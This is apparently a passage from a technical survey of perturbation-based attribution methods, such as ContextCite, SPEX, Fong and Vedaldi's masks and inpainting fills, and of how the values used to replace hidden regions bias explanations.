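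Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with the models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries. The first test removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured the drop in log-probability. The second removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the summed scores ranked the resulting probabilities correctly. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and leave-one-out, and using up to 256 runs improved it further. Both tests remain in use, for instance in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026). The ranking test is fairly lenient, because a surrogate can rank the masks well and still misjudge the size of the effects.

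ContextCite also ranked a planted malicious instruction as the most influential part of the text more than 95% of the time. A linear surrogate suits this task because a successful attack usually depends on one passage. A high score means that the passage caused the answer, whether or not the passage supports it. If a model gives a wrong answer because it misread a sentence, that sentence should score highly.

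Some commercial models return text without probabilities. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) trains a separate surrogate model with 181 million parameters for this case. The paper also adapts LIME to whole sentences for comparison, scoring each mask by how much worse the generated answer gets.

### Recovering interactions

Linear scores can be misleading for language. In "Her acting never fails to impress", the words "never" and "fails" are each negative but have a positive meaning together. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEX* that methods with one score per word give both words positive scores and miss the double negative. SPEX looks for the important combinations directly and can handle inputs of about 1,000 regions.

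It relies on a Fourier transform for masks. Let sᵢ be −1 if region i is visible and +1 if it is hidden. Any function of the masks is a sum of products of these signs, each with its own coefficient. For two regions:

- Both needed: f = ¼ − ¼s₁ − ¼s₂ + ¼s₁s₂
- Either suffices: f = ¾ − ¼s₁ − ¼s₂ − ¼s₁s₂

The single-region coefficients are the same in both lines, but the pair's coefficient has the opposite sign, a difference that the linear fit lost.

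With 100 regions there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible coefficients, one for each combination of regions, so SPEX depends on nearly all of them being close to zero. It runs the model on structured batches of 256 masks. Within a batch, the coefficients add up into 256 totals, and because large coefficients are rare, many totals contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the batch with certain regions switched from visible to hidden or the reverse. This flips a coefficient's sign if an odd number of the regions in its combination are switched. The pattern of flips over many repeats identifies the combination. Kang and colleagues choose the switches using an error-correcting code from digital communications, so SPEX can still identify the combination when a few signs are wrong. Once SPEX has found a coefficient, it subtracts it from the totals and searches for more.

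For 100 regions this takes three batches in 41 versions each, or 3 × 41 × 256 = 31,488 runs. For 1,000 regions it takes 43,008, so the number of runs grows slowly with input length. The method makes little sense for very short inputs, since 11 words have only 2,048 possible masks and one could try them all.

Kang and colleagues measured R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. They used DistilBERT, a small classifier, for the film reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for the questions. HotpotQA questions require facts from several articles, and DROP questions require steps such as counting or sorting. The last two columns show results for linear surrogates with and without proximity weights.

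| Input | SPEX | LIME | Banzhaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews, 64–127 words | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

SPEX has the highest R² in every row, but its lead is small on the longer questions, and it leaves more than a third of the variation in the last two rows unexplained. A surrogate that includes every pair does about as well where that is feasible, scoring 0.59 to SPEX's 0.57 on HotpotQA texts of 32 to 63 sentences. The main advantage of SPEX is therefore that it scales to inputs with too many pairs to try. The masks in this test also hide about half of the text, so the R² reflects the model's behaviour on heavily damaged inputs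 and may be less informative about small edits.

One case study in *SPEX* checks the method's scores by deleting a whole sentence. Llama-3.2-3B was right only 11.8% of the time on a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's last sentence, which says that pulling the lever might cause strain. That sentence should have made the correct answer easier, yet deleting it raised accuracy to 20.8%.

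Kang and colleagues also found that SPEX's interactions were a better match than those of other interaction methods for the sentences people had marked as necessary to answer HotpotQA questions. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the annotators marked a flat set of text, not interactions. It adds that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets.

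Independent work supports the assumption that few interactions matter. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that the strongest 3 to 5% of interactions reproduce a language model's output on all 2ⁿ masks with very little error. Checking every mask is possible only when n is small.

### Cheaper alternatives

Tens of thousands of runs per answer are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut the number by about a factor of ten with no loss of faithfulness. They noticed that important interactions tend to be hierarchical, so if a set of three regions matters, the pairs inside it usually matter too. In two tasks, dropping one region from one of the strongest interactions left a set that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

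Boosted decision trees are good at learning such hierarchies because each split builds on the ones above it. ProxySPEX draws ordinary random masks, runs the language model on them, and trains a boosted ensemble to predict the outputs. It then computes the Fourier coefficients from the trees. At a split on region i, suppose a set T of other regions has coefficient h on the hidden side and v on the visible side. Then T gets (h + v) / 2, and T together with i gets (h − v) / 2. A tree that tests region 1 and then region 2 gives ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼ for the "both needed" function, as above. About 200 coefficients are enough to keep nearly all of the ensemble's accuracy.

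Butler and colleagues used between 2n log₂ n and 8n log₂ n masks for n regions, or about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 regions. On 1,000 new masks per input, ProxySPEX predicted the outputs roughly 15 to 25% better than a linear Lasso surrogate, averaged over four datasets. ProxySPEX kept improving as masks were added, while the linear surrogate stopped. ProxySPEX cut running time by a factor of about 3 for DistilBERT and 5 for a larger image-and-text model, which was less than it cut the number of model runs. It does worse when interactions have no hierarchy, as Butler and colleagues showed with an artificial function built from ten random sets of five features whose smaller subsets did not matter.

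Estimating interactions is not always worth the extra runs. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) hides attention heads, which are components inside the model, instead of parts of the prompt. In a search for the five heads most important for arithmetic problems, its method, which ignores interactions, did about as well with 300 runs as ProxySPEX did with 500. ProxySPEX was at a slight disadvantage because its developers had used 5,000 runs in similar experiments, but it also had only 96 heads to search, compared with 1,024 for the other method.

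*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) argues that surrogates offer no guarantee of accuracy for modern models, and instead estimates all leave-one-out scores at once. For a permitted error ε, the number of model calls grows in proportion to √(log(1/ε)) / ε and does not depend on prompt length. The paper also proves that no method with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

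The guarantee requires the output to respond smoothly when tokens are partly suppressed, and experiments on Llama-3.2-1B were consistent with this. Each call also needs gradients from inside the model, so the method can't be used on closed models. Even a perfect estimate would miss the importance of redundant passages, as leave-one-out does.

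## Searching for the smallest decisive region

RISE and LIME run a model on many randomly masked copies of an image and combine the results. Another approach is to search for a single mask that changes the prediction while hiding as little of the image as possible. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017) turned this search into an optimisation problem.

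Their mask m gives each pixel u a value between 0 and 1. A pixel with a value of 1 stays as it is, and a pixel with a value of 0 gets a strong blur (a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels). Values in between give a weaker blur. The search looks for the mask that minimises

L(m) = f_c(x, m) + λ₁ Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂ Σ |∇m(u)|^β

where f_c(x, m) is the model's probability for class c on the partly blurred image. This first term is small when the blur hides what the network needs to recognise the class. The second term adds up how much the mask hides. Without it, blurring the whole image would usually be good enough. The third term penalises roughness. Here ∇m(u) is the change in the mask from one pixel to the next, and β is 3. A jump from 0 to 1 between neighbouring pixels costs 1, but the same change in four equal steps costs only 4 × 0.25³ ≈ 0.06, so soft, rounded shapes are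 cheap. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two penalties count.

The mask starts as a blurred circle in the centre of the image, just large enough to cause 99% of the drop that blurring everything would cause. At each step the model runs forwards to produce the output and backwards to compute ∂L/∂m(u), the rate at which L changes with each mask value. Every value then moves slightly in the direction that lowers L:

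m(u) ← m(u) − η × ∂L/∂m(u)

Fong and Vedaldi took 300 such steps, using a standard optimiser that adapts the step size η. Unlike occlusion, the search accounts for the effect of removing many parts of the image together. It needs gradients from inside the model, even though the paper's title refers to "black boxes".

Anyone can check the resulting mask by editing the photograph. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon rather than the jar of sauce, and blurring each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more. Fong and Vedaldi suspect that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars. In a picture of a truck, another method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring it raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

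### Deletion and preservation

The objective above is for deletion, which means finding the smallest region whose removal destroys the prediction. Preservation instead looks for the smallest region that sustains the prediction on its own. The search then minimises λ Σ m(u) − f_c(x, m), where the first term penalises every pixel kept.

The two questions can have very different answers. The table gives the value of each objective for the functions from the section on occlusion, where either of two regions suffices or both are needed. Each region has an area of 1, λ is 0.1 and the roughness penalty is left out. The lowest value in each column is best.

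| Regions kept | Deletion, either suffices | Deletion, both needed | Preservation, either suffices | Preservation, both needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Only A, or only B | 1.1 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If either region A or region B is enough for the prediction, the best deletion mask hides both, while the best preservation mask keeps only one, and it can be either. If the prediction needs both regions, hiding A works as well as hiding B for deletion, and the best preservation mask keeps both.

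*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows the same pattern in a photograph of seals. A tiny region with part of one seal's face was enough for the classifier to be over 90% confident in "seal". Destroying the prediction took a much larger mask, because the mask had to remove the evidence from all the seals.

In the either-suffices case, A and B are each sufficient alone, so neither is necessary. A deletion mask that covers both doesn't mean that the model needs A, or that it needs B, and a preservation mask that keeps A doesn't mean that the model ignores B. If several masks are equally good, the search returns only one, and the reader can't tell that the others exist.

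Dabkowski and Gal combine the two questions and look for a small region that sustains the prediction and whose removal destroys it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses a similar notion, a "complete explanation", which is both sufficient and necessary. Combining the questions makes the answer unique in the example, but it can't distinguish the case where either A or B suffices alone from the case where both are needed, because it selects A and B together in both.

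Listing several sufficient regions does distinguish them. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, do this in three steps:

1. Hide the feature whose loss lowers the output least, and repeat until everything is hidden.
2. Restore the features in reverse order until the output reaches a chosen threshold. The restored features form a sufficient subset.
3. Hide that subset permanently and start again with the rest. Stop when the remaining features can no longer reach the threshold.

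This method returns A and B as separate subsets when either is enough for the function's output, and as one subset when both are needed. For a beer review that a model rated positive for aroma, it found three separate passages that were each enough for that rating. It can miss alternatives that overlap, because it removes each subset before searching for the next. It is also slow on large inputs. Finding the first subset takes 1,225 model runs for an image divided into 49 patches, but more than a billion for one treated as 50,176 separate pixels.

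In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues searched for sufficient regions in the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They divided each image into 49 patches and counted a region as sufficient if VGG kept at least 90% of its original confidence. For 80% of the images, 10 patches or fewer were enough. Some images had several such regions, including one of a goldfinch that the network recognised from any of three different parts. The paper's figures conflict on how common this is. One table gives an average of 1.87 non-overlapping regions per image for the widest search, while another shows only one region for 79% of images.

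Showing people several sufficient regions seems to help them predict a network's behavior. In a user study in *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), participants predicted how a network would respond when part of an image was covered. A diagram of several such regions raised their accuracy from 57% to 86%, while single heatmaps made no significant difference.

### Masks that fool the network

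A mask for a 224×224 image has 50,176 adjustable values, and a gradient search over them can find a mask that makes the network misclassify the image without hiding the object. Neural networks are vulnerable to such adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause a mistake. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph of a cat almost invisibly, yet the classifier no longer recognises a tabby cat. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask produced swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp patterns to the sky and left the pole untouched.

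These masks achieve a low L and reveal a weakness in the network. But they don't show which parts of an ordinary photograph the prediction depends on, because ordinary photographs don't contain such patterns.

Fong and Vedaldi make these artefacts harder to produce. Blurring helps because it creates sharp contrasts less easily than grey or noise does. They also optimise a mask of only 28 × 28 values and enlarge it smoothly by a factor of eight, so it cannot contain fine detail. The roughness penalty discourages irregular shapes within that small grid. At each step, they also shift the image relative to the mask by a few random pixels, and they minimise the average result. After a shift of two pixels, a blur over the whole pole still works, but a pattern that depends on exact alignment with the pixels fails.

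To test the result, Fong and Vedaldi simplified the masks for 5,000 images into binary masks and applied them with blur, noise and a constant colour. The class score fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that the masks had found important regions and not just artefacts. However, smooth masks are imprecise, and Fong and Vedaldi noticed that they worked poorly on very small objects.

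### Fixing the area in advance

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ are still hard to choose. In the either-suffices example, the loss is 2λ if the mask hides both regions and 1 if it hides neither, so with λ = 0.6 the best deletion mask hides nothing. Choosing the weights is no easier for a photograph, because probability, area and roughness have no common unit. Different weights give different masks, and there is no basis for deciding which one to believe.

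Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove this trade-off by fixing the area first. For a given area a, such as 10% of the image, they look for the mask m_a that keeps exactly that much and makes the class score as high as possible. They repeat this for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and report the smallest one that reaches a threshold f₀:

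a* = min { a : f_c(x, m_a) ≥ f₀ }

The threshold f₀ is the score of the full image. The mask for a* is an extremal perturbation, meaning that if the search has worked, no smaller mask on the list of areas reaches f₀. A gradient search can miss the best mask, so this is not guaranteed in practice.

To enforce the area, the method sorts the mask's values and compares them with a list of zeros followed by as many ones as the target area requires. With four pixels and an area of 50%, the target is (0, 0, 1, 1). A mask with sorted values (0.1, 0.2, 0.8, 0.9) has a squared error of 0.1. A mask of four 0.5s has the same total area but an error of 1, so the penalty also pushes values towards 0 or 1. This penalty has a weight too, but it is set so high that the area is practically fixed and the exact weight hardly matters. The method builds every mask from soft discs of a fixed shape, so it doesn't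 need a separate penalty for smoothness.

Fong and colleagues say that this removes all tunable settings from the optimisation. Users no longer have to tune the weights, but they still choose the threshold, the width of the discs and the strength of the blur.

The series of masks also shows how the score changes as the area grows. For 98.45% of ImageNet validation images, the score rose steadily up to a*. For one photograph of a porcupine, 15% of the image produced a higher score than the whole image did.

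Both papers used the pointing game, which tests a map's highest point and also appears in the RISE paper. On about 20,000 photographs from the COCO collection, the 2017 masks scored 37.5%, compared with 27.9% for always pointing at the centre, 44.5% for ordinary occlusion and 51.0% for the best method. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected to do well, since the smallest decisive region can be something next to the object, such as a spoon. Their masks did better at finding the smallest box that suppresses the class score when blurred, a task much closer to what the method optimises.

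The 2019 results, in percent, come from different networks and a larger set of COCO photographs, so they are not comparable with the 37.5%:

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre of the image | 69.6 | 69.6 | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| RISE | 86.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6 | 90.4 | 54.2 | 57.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 88.0 | 88.9 | 51.5 | 56.5 |

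Extremal perturbations beat RISE in every column, by 0.7 to 2.5 points, but scored below Grad-CAM in three of the four. Because on-off masks have no single highest point, Fong and colleagues had to add up masks of four sizes and blur the total.

### Reducing a question to one word

A sufficient region may make no sense to a person. Feng, Wallace and colleagues tested this on text in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), using input reduction. This method repeatedly removes the least important word and recomputes the importance of the others for as long as the model's answer stays the same.

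One model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. When input reduction shortened the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

Such short remainders were typical. On average, 2.27 words remained of questions about a paragraph and 2.30 of questions about a picture. In a third task, where the model judges how one sentence relates to another, 1.50 words of the second sentence remained. People scored 31.7 out of 100 on the shortened questions about paragraphs, compared with 80.6 on the full questions. Feng and colleagues also asked people to choose between these remainders and randomly shortened questions, and people picked each about half the time.

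Feng and colleagues attribute these results to overconfidence, because training doesn't teach a model to be uncertain about fragments. They fine-tuned the models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs, which barely changed accuracy on normal inputs. The question previously reduced to "did" was now reduced to "spend Astor money on ?". For questions about a paragraph, the average number of words left rose to 4.97, and the scores of people given only those words rose to 51.6.

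Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, doubt this explanation. They repeated the experiment with BERT and XLNet, language models whose extensive pretraining should improve estimates of their own uncertainty. Questions from six datasets still shrank to between one and three tokens on average. The remainders also helped models trained on other datasets, closing 46.6% of the gap between randomly shortened and full questions. Fine-tuning against them lowered scores on other datasets by an average of 2.7 points. Longpre and colleagues conclude that the remainders may contain useful signals that people don't recognise.

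Part of the explanation may simply be that the paragraph, which both teams left intact, often contains one obvious candidate answer. In SQuAD, a widely used dataset, 40% of the remainders were completely empty, so the model could find the answer without any question. The word "did" was therefore sufficient only together with the paragraph, and this does not show that the model based its answer on the word.

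*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in images. The researchers reduced small CIFAR-10 photographs to the 5% of pixels that best preserved the prediction. A network with 92.5% accuracy on full images was equally accurate on these scattered pixels, while people were 19.2% accurate. On ImageNet, about 9% of the pixels were enough for 90% confidence, and in a picture of a pizza, those pixels were mostly on the plate and the table.

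These pixels could be artefacts like the swirls on the cup, since pixels chosen with one network gave 94.8% accuracy on that network but under 30% on three others, including a retrained copy. Carter and colleagues argue that the pixels are real patterns in the data, because new networks trained only on such pixels reached nearly full accuracy on similarly reduced test images. This evidence is weaker than it looks because a trained network chose which pixels to keep, so their positions alone may reveal the class.

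### Faster and more stable masks

Searching separately for each image is slow. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network on 250,000 images to predict the mask in one pass, so it can process more than a hundred images a second. Sarpong and Commey warn that users must also verify this second network.

Recent work varies how the objective is set up. *SSplain* (2025), developed for a classifier of an eye disease in premature babies, makes sparsity a strict constraint and keeps smoothness as a penalty. *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability* (2026) trains the masking network and the classifier together. Joint training can encourage the classifier to rely on compact regions, but it can't explain a model that has already been trained.

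Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, return to the preservation question with SEAMS, a method that adjusts the permitted area during the search instead of trying a list of areas. It still has one penalty weight, but the same value worked for every network they tested. SEAMS replaces hidden pixels with a mixture of a blurred copy of the image and a warped, recoloured copy, since blur alone leaves colours and textures that a network can still use. Random crops, rotations and colour changes at each step serve the same purpose as Fong and Vedaldi's small shifts.

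In one test, Trędowicz and colleagues kept each method's top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest from their surroundings. With the pixels SEAMS selected, the image network ViT-B/16 still gave the original class an average probability of 74.2%, compared with 56.4% for the next best method and 23.7% for extremal perturbations. The test favours SEAMS because it measures exactly what SEAMS optimises, but extremal perturbations are also designed to find sufficient regions and had a similar number of model runs. The SEAMS search took 49 seconds per image, and a version that took 5 seconds still outperformed the other methods.

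Masks from different random starting points were fairly similar, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. Masks for two different types of network correlated at only about 0.3, which Trędowicz and colleagues take as a sign that the networks rely on different evidence. That may be right, but a network can have several sufficient regions, so the region found for one network might also be sufficient for the other. Swapping the masks between the networks would test this. Trędowicz and colleagues also caution that each region is sufficient only in combination with the mixture that fills the rest of the image.

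## What replaces a removed region

The central objection to most of the methods described so far concerns the fill, and it has four steps:

1. Most models need a value for every feature.
2. A method that hides a region must therefore fill it with something.
3. The model responds to the fill as well as to the rest of the input.
4. The measured change in the output therefore mixes the effect of losing information with the effect of the fill.

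Let F be the output the model would give if it could simply do without the region, and let h be its output with the fill in place. The occlusion score is then

f(x) − h = (f(x) − F) + (F − h)

The first bracket is the effect of the lost information, and the second is the effect of the fill. Suppose a photograph scores 0.90 for "dog", would score 0.85 without a patch of lawn, and scores 0.60 when a grey square covers that patch. The lawn gets an attribution of 0.30, but only 0.05 of this comes from losing the lawn. A user can measure f(x) and h but not F, so they can't tell from the attribution alone how much of it comes from the fill.

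Step 1 does not hold for some models, including trees, language models that read a shortened prompt, and some image networks that can skip patches. For other models, the argument is hard to dispute, and the important question is how large the second bracket is.

### Simple fills

Black is a popular fill because its pixel values are zero, and a zero adds nothing to a weighted sum. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) points out that this reasoning fails if the model also adds constants or if only part of the image is black. A black fill also can't hide something already black. If a network recognises a black cat by its ears, covering them with black changes few pixels, so the ears may score close to zero.

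The dataset's average colour is less extreme, but a flat patch of it still has sharp edges and no texture. Random noise has texture, but of a kind that photographs rarely contain.

A blur looks more natural but leaves information behind. Covert and colleagues note that it doesn't remove large, smooth objects such as mountains. They also don't count it as true removal, because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones. Jain and colleagues blurred whole photographs about as strongly as Fong and Vedaldi had, and could still roughly tell what was in them. A blur can therefore make an important region look unimportant.

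### Fills for sound

The effect of a fill is easy to see in sound classifiers, because they have classes for silence and noise. García-Peguinho, Kelly and colleagues (2026) tested three fills on 1,100 clips in *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition*. The classifiers take spectrograms as input, which show how loud each frequency is at each moment, so a method can hide regions of a sound much as it would hide regions of a photograph.

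The researchers first replaced the whole clip with the fill. The table lists each of the three classifiers' most frequent top prediction and its average confidence. The two versions of PANNs differ only in that one was trained on spectrograms with parts set to zero.

| Fill | AST | PANNs | PANNs trained with zeros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeros | Silence (0.61) | Silence (0.33) | Music (0.19) |
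| Average loudness of each frequency | Mains hum (0.69) | Buzzer (0.22) | Sine wave (0.51) |
| Noise | White noise (0.47) | White noise (0.34) | Static (0.23) |

None of the fills was neutral. Holding each frequency at its average loudness produces a steady tone, which AST labelled "mains hum" for 857 of the 1,100 clips. García-Peguinho and colleagues would call a fill neutral only if every class got a probability of 0.5. That standard is strange, because a good classifier with no information would give each class a probability that matches how common it is, and the label "music" may partly reflect this. But a confident prediction of "mains hum" is clearly a response to the fill.

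They then hid random parts of each clip, using 9,600 masks per clip, and tracked the raw scores of all 527 classes. If restoring parts of a clip simply moved the output from the fill towards the original, the scores would follow a straight line between the two. Let d be the change in scores from the fully filled clip to the original, and Δ the change from the fully filled clip to a partly masked one. Then

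τ = (Δ · d) / ‖d‖²

is the progress along the line, and ‖Δ − τd‖ is the distance from it. With two classes, d = (4, 0) and Δ = (2, 2), the progress is 0.5 and the distance from the line is 2, or 71% of the total change of 2.83. In the experiment, this percentage averaged between 41% and 77%, depending on the classifier and the fill. Attribution methods usually track the score of just one class, so they miss most of this movement.

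The percentage overstates the effect of the fill, though, because the content of a clip can also move the scores off the line. For example, half of a clip with a dog barking over music may contain only music.

Training with zeros roughly halved the variation across masks in distance from the line when the fill was also zeros. It made little difference for the other two fills, so training a model with one fill doesn't seem to prepare it for others.

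### Crossword puzzles and mazes

Jain and colleagues measured the effect on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet. They divided each into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and blacked out more and more of them. When they blacked out half the patches at random, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". This is understandable, since a photograph full of black squares looks somewhat like a crossword. ResNet-50 classified one picture of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black.

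Lost information alone is an unlikely explanation. The predictions changed quickly even when the researchers started by removing the least salient patches, which tend to be background. With a quarter of the image black, the new predictions were also largely unrelated to the original ones according to WordNet, a database that organises concepts by meaning. A network that had only lost some detail would be more likely to mistake the flatworm for something similar, such as a sea slug. The same pattern appeared when the researchers filled the patches with the average colour or random colours, removed irregular regions, or tested other convolutional networks. It was weaker with a blur and with very large patches.

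This matters for attributions because LIME fits its surrogate to predictions on such images. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours, setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For all 28 pairs of colours, they compared the lists of top-scoring patches using the Jaccard index, which is the number of patches on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For ResNet-50, the lists agreed little better than random ones. Two random lists of 20 patches out of 196 share about two patches, for an index of about 0.05. Most of these colours are far more garish than the fills people normally use, so the lists for black and grey might agree better than those for the average pair.

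Jain and colleagues also blacked out the patches that LIME ranked highest and recorded how often the prediction changed. LIME's explanations of ResNet-50 did no better than explanations of a different network or random rankings. Masks from a version of Fong and Vedaldi's method also did no better than random. These results don't prove that the explanations were wrong. If blacking out almost any patches changes the prediction, good and bad rankings will score alike. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with half the patches blacked out, LIME's explanations of that network did better than the alternatives.

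### Dropping tokens

ResNet-50 slides small filters across the image, so it needs a complete rectangle of pixels. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a token (a list of numbers that also records the patch's position), and passes the set of tokens through its layers. These layers accept sets of any size, so a user can hide a patch by leaving out its token rather than filling the patch with other pixels.

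Jain and colleagues did this with ViT-S, a transformer of similar size to ResNet-50. With half the tokens removed, its predictions were still spread about evenly over the classes. When a prediction changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. In the test that removes the top-ranked patches, LIME's explanations of ViT-S did clearly better than its explanations of other networks and random rankings.

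Part of this improvement comes from the network rather than from dropping the tokens, since ViT-S was also much less affected than ResNet-50 when the researchers blacked out its patches. The explanations also agreed perfectly across the eight colours, as expected for a method that doesn't use colours.

An image with missing tokens is still unusual for a network that always had a full set in training. However, training ViT-S with half the tokens missing barely changed how it responded to gaps, which suggests that the original network already handled them well. The main drawbacks are practical, since dropping tokens requires access to the network's internals, works only for whole patches, and doesn't allow the partly transparent masks that a gradient search needs.

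### Averages over other data

Another approach is to try many realistic fills and average the outputs. Let x_S be the visible features and X_H random values for the hidden ones. The marginal average draws the hidden values from other cases, regardless of what remains visible:

F(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) ]

The conditional average draws values that fit the visible features:

F(x_S) = E[ f(x_S, X_H) | X_S = x_S ]

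Marginal and conditional averages can give the same pixel different scores. Suppose images have two pixels, each black (0) or white (1) equally often, and the pixels match in 90% of images. The model returns 1 if both are white and 0 otherwise. When the second pixel of an all-white image is hidden, the model's average output is 0.5 if replacement values are drawn from all images (marginal) and 0.9 if they are drawn only from images whose first pixel is white (conditional). The pixel's score is the drop from the original output of 1, so it is 0.5 with the marginal average and 0.1 with the conditional average.

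Under the marginal average, half the test images are mismatched, compared with only 10% of real images, so the result depends heavily on how the model treats rare inputs. The conditional average avoids this, but it can lead an attribution method to credit a pixel the model ignores. Suppose a different model returns the value of the first pixel and ignores the second. With both pixels hidden, the average output is 0.5. Revealing that the second pixel is white raises the conditional average to 0.9, because the first pixel is then likely to be white too. A method that credits features for such increases will therefore credit the second pixel.

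Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional average is the only choice consistent with the basic rules of probability, though they acknowledge that other researchers see advantages in the marginal average. Both seem defensible because they answer different questions. The conditional average shows how much we can learn about the model's output from a feature, including through what the feature implies about other features, whereas the marginal average shows how the model itself uses the feature.

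The result also depends on how the replacement values are drawn. A marginal average can use whole patches copied from other photographs or draw each pixel separately, but drawing pixels separately turns the patch into speckle. For tabular data, LIME draws the replacement for a categorical feature from values other than the original, so the replacement depends on the value it is supposed to hide.

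### Prediction difference analysis

Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko's method from 2008, called prediction difference analysis, uses such averages. They considered marking a feature as unknown, which few models allow, and retraining the model without it, which is too slow for large networks. Their third option was to average the prediction over the feature's possible values:

p(c | x without i) = Σ p(xᵢ | other features) × p(c | other features, xᵢ)

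The first factor is hard to estimate, so they replaced it with p(xᵢ), the overall frequency of each value. This gives a marginal average. Zintgraf and colleagues call this "a very crude approximation" for images, where a pixel depends heavily on its neighbours, and moved closer to the conditional average:

1. Choose a patch of 10 × 10 pixels and the 14 × 14 square around it.
2. Draw ten new versions of the patch that fit the 96 surrounding pixels, using a multivariate normal distribution fitted to image patches.
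3. Run the classifier on each version and average the probabilities of the class.
4. Score the patch by the drop from the original probability to this average, on the same log-odds scale as before.

Zintgraf and colleagues compared this with a marginal version that copied patches from the same position in other photographs. For pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, the conditional maps were more concentrated on the object. In the saxophone picture, the marginal version gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours.

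When the replacement is predicted from the surrounding image, a region gets a high score only if it affects the classifier's prediction and is hard to guess from its surroundings. The map therefore depends partly on how predictable the photograph is. For example, a classifier may recognise fire engines by large areas of red, but each red patch scores close to zero because it is easy to predict from the red around it. This means a more focused map is not necessarily more accurate.

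The normal distribution is also a simple model of image patches, and Zintgraf and colleagues expected better generative models to lower the scores of predictable pixels further. But better fills don't help when the rest of the image is enough to keep the output high. Gu and Tresp (2019) show in *Contextual Prediction Difference Analysis for Explaining Individual Image Classifications* that the method can fail on such saturated classifiers.

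### Generated content

Image generators can now fill a removed region with detailed, realistic content, a technique called inpainting. But if a user hides a dog's head, a good generator may draw another head to match the rest of the dog, and the prediction then barely changes.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, get around this by choosing what the generator should draw. They studied a model that finds harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay in Alaska, using the 44 test photographs in which it was at least 40% confident of a seal. The generator, Stable Diffusion, made three kinds of edits:

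| Edit | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Replace seals with ice or water | No seals detected in 36 of 44 images |
| Replace seals with boats | 20 convincing boats, 10 of them still detected as seals |
| Put the original seals on new backgrounds | Detection lost in 42 of 660 images |

Unlike occlusion with a small patch, the background edits replaced all the surroundings at once, even with offices and cities. The detector still found the seals 94% of the time, which is good evidence that it doesn't need the usual surroundings. It did worse on beaches, where it missed the seals in 32% of images. Some of the new backgrounds also caused false detections, such as clouds detected as seals.

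The boat edits revealed a real weakness in the detector, but also the limits of the approach. In 24 of the 44 images, the generator removed the seal without adding a convincing boat. Two similar-looking boats could also produce opposite results, with no detection for one and a confidence of 0.45 for the other. Aghakishiyeva and colleagues attribute this partly to the generator and partly to the detector. They also warn that a generator's own biases affect what it puts in a scene. Realistic fills make strange inputs less likely, but the result still depends on what the generator draws.

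### Measuring and correcting the bias

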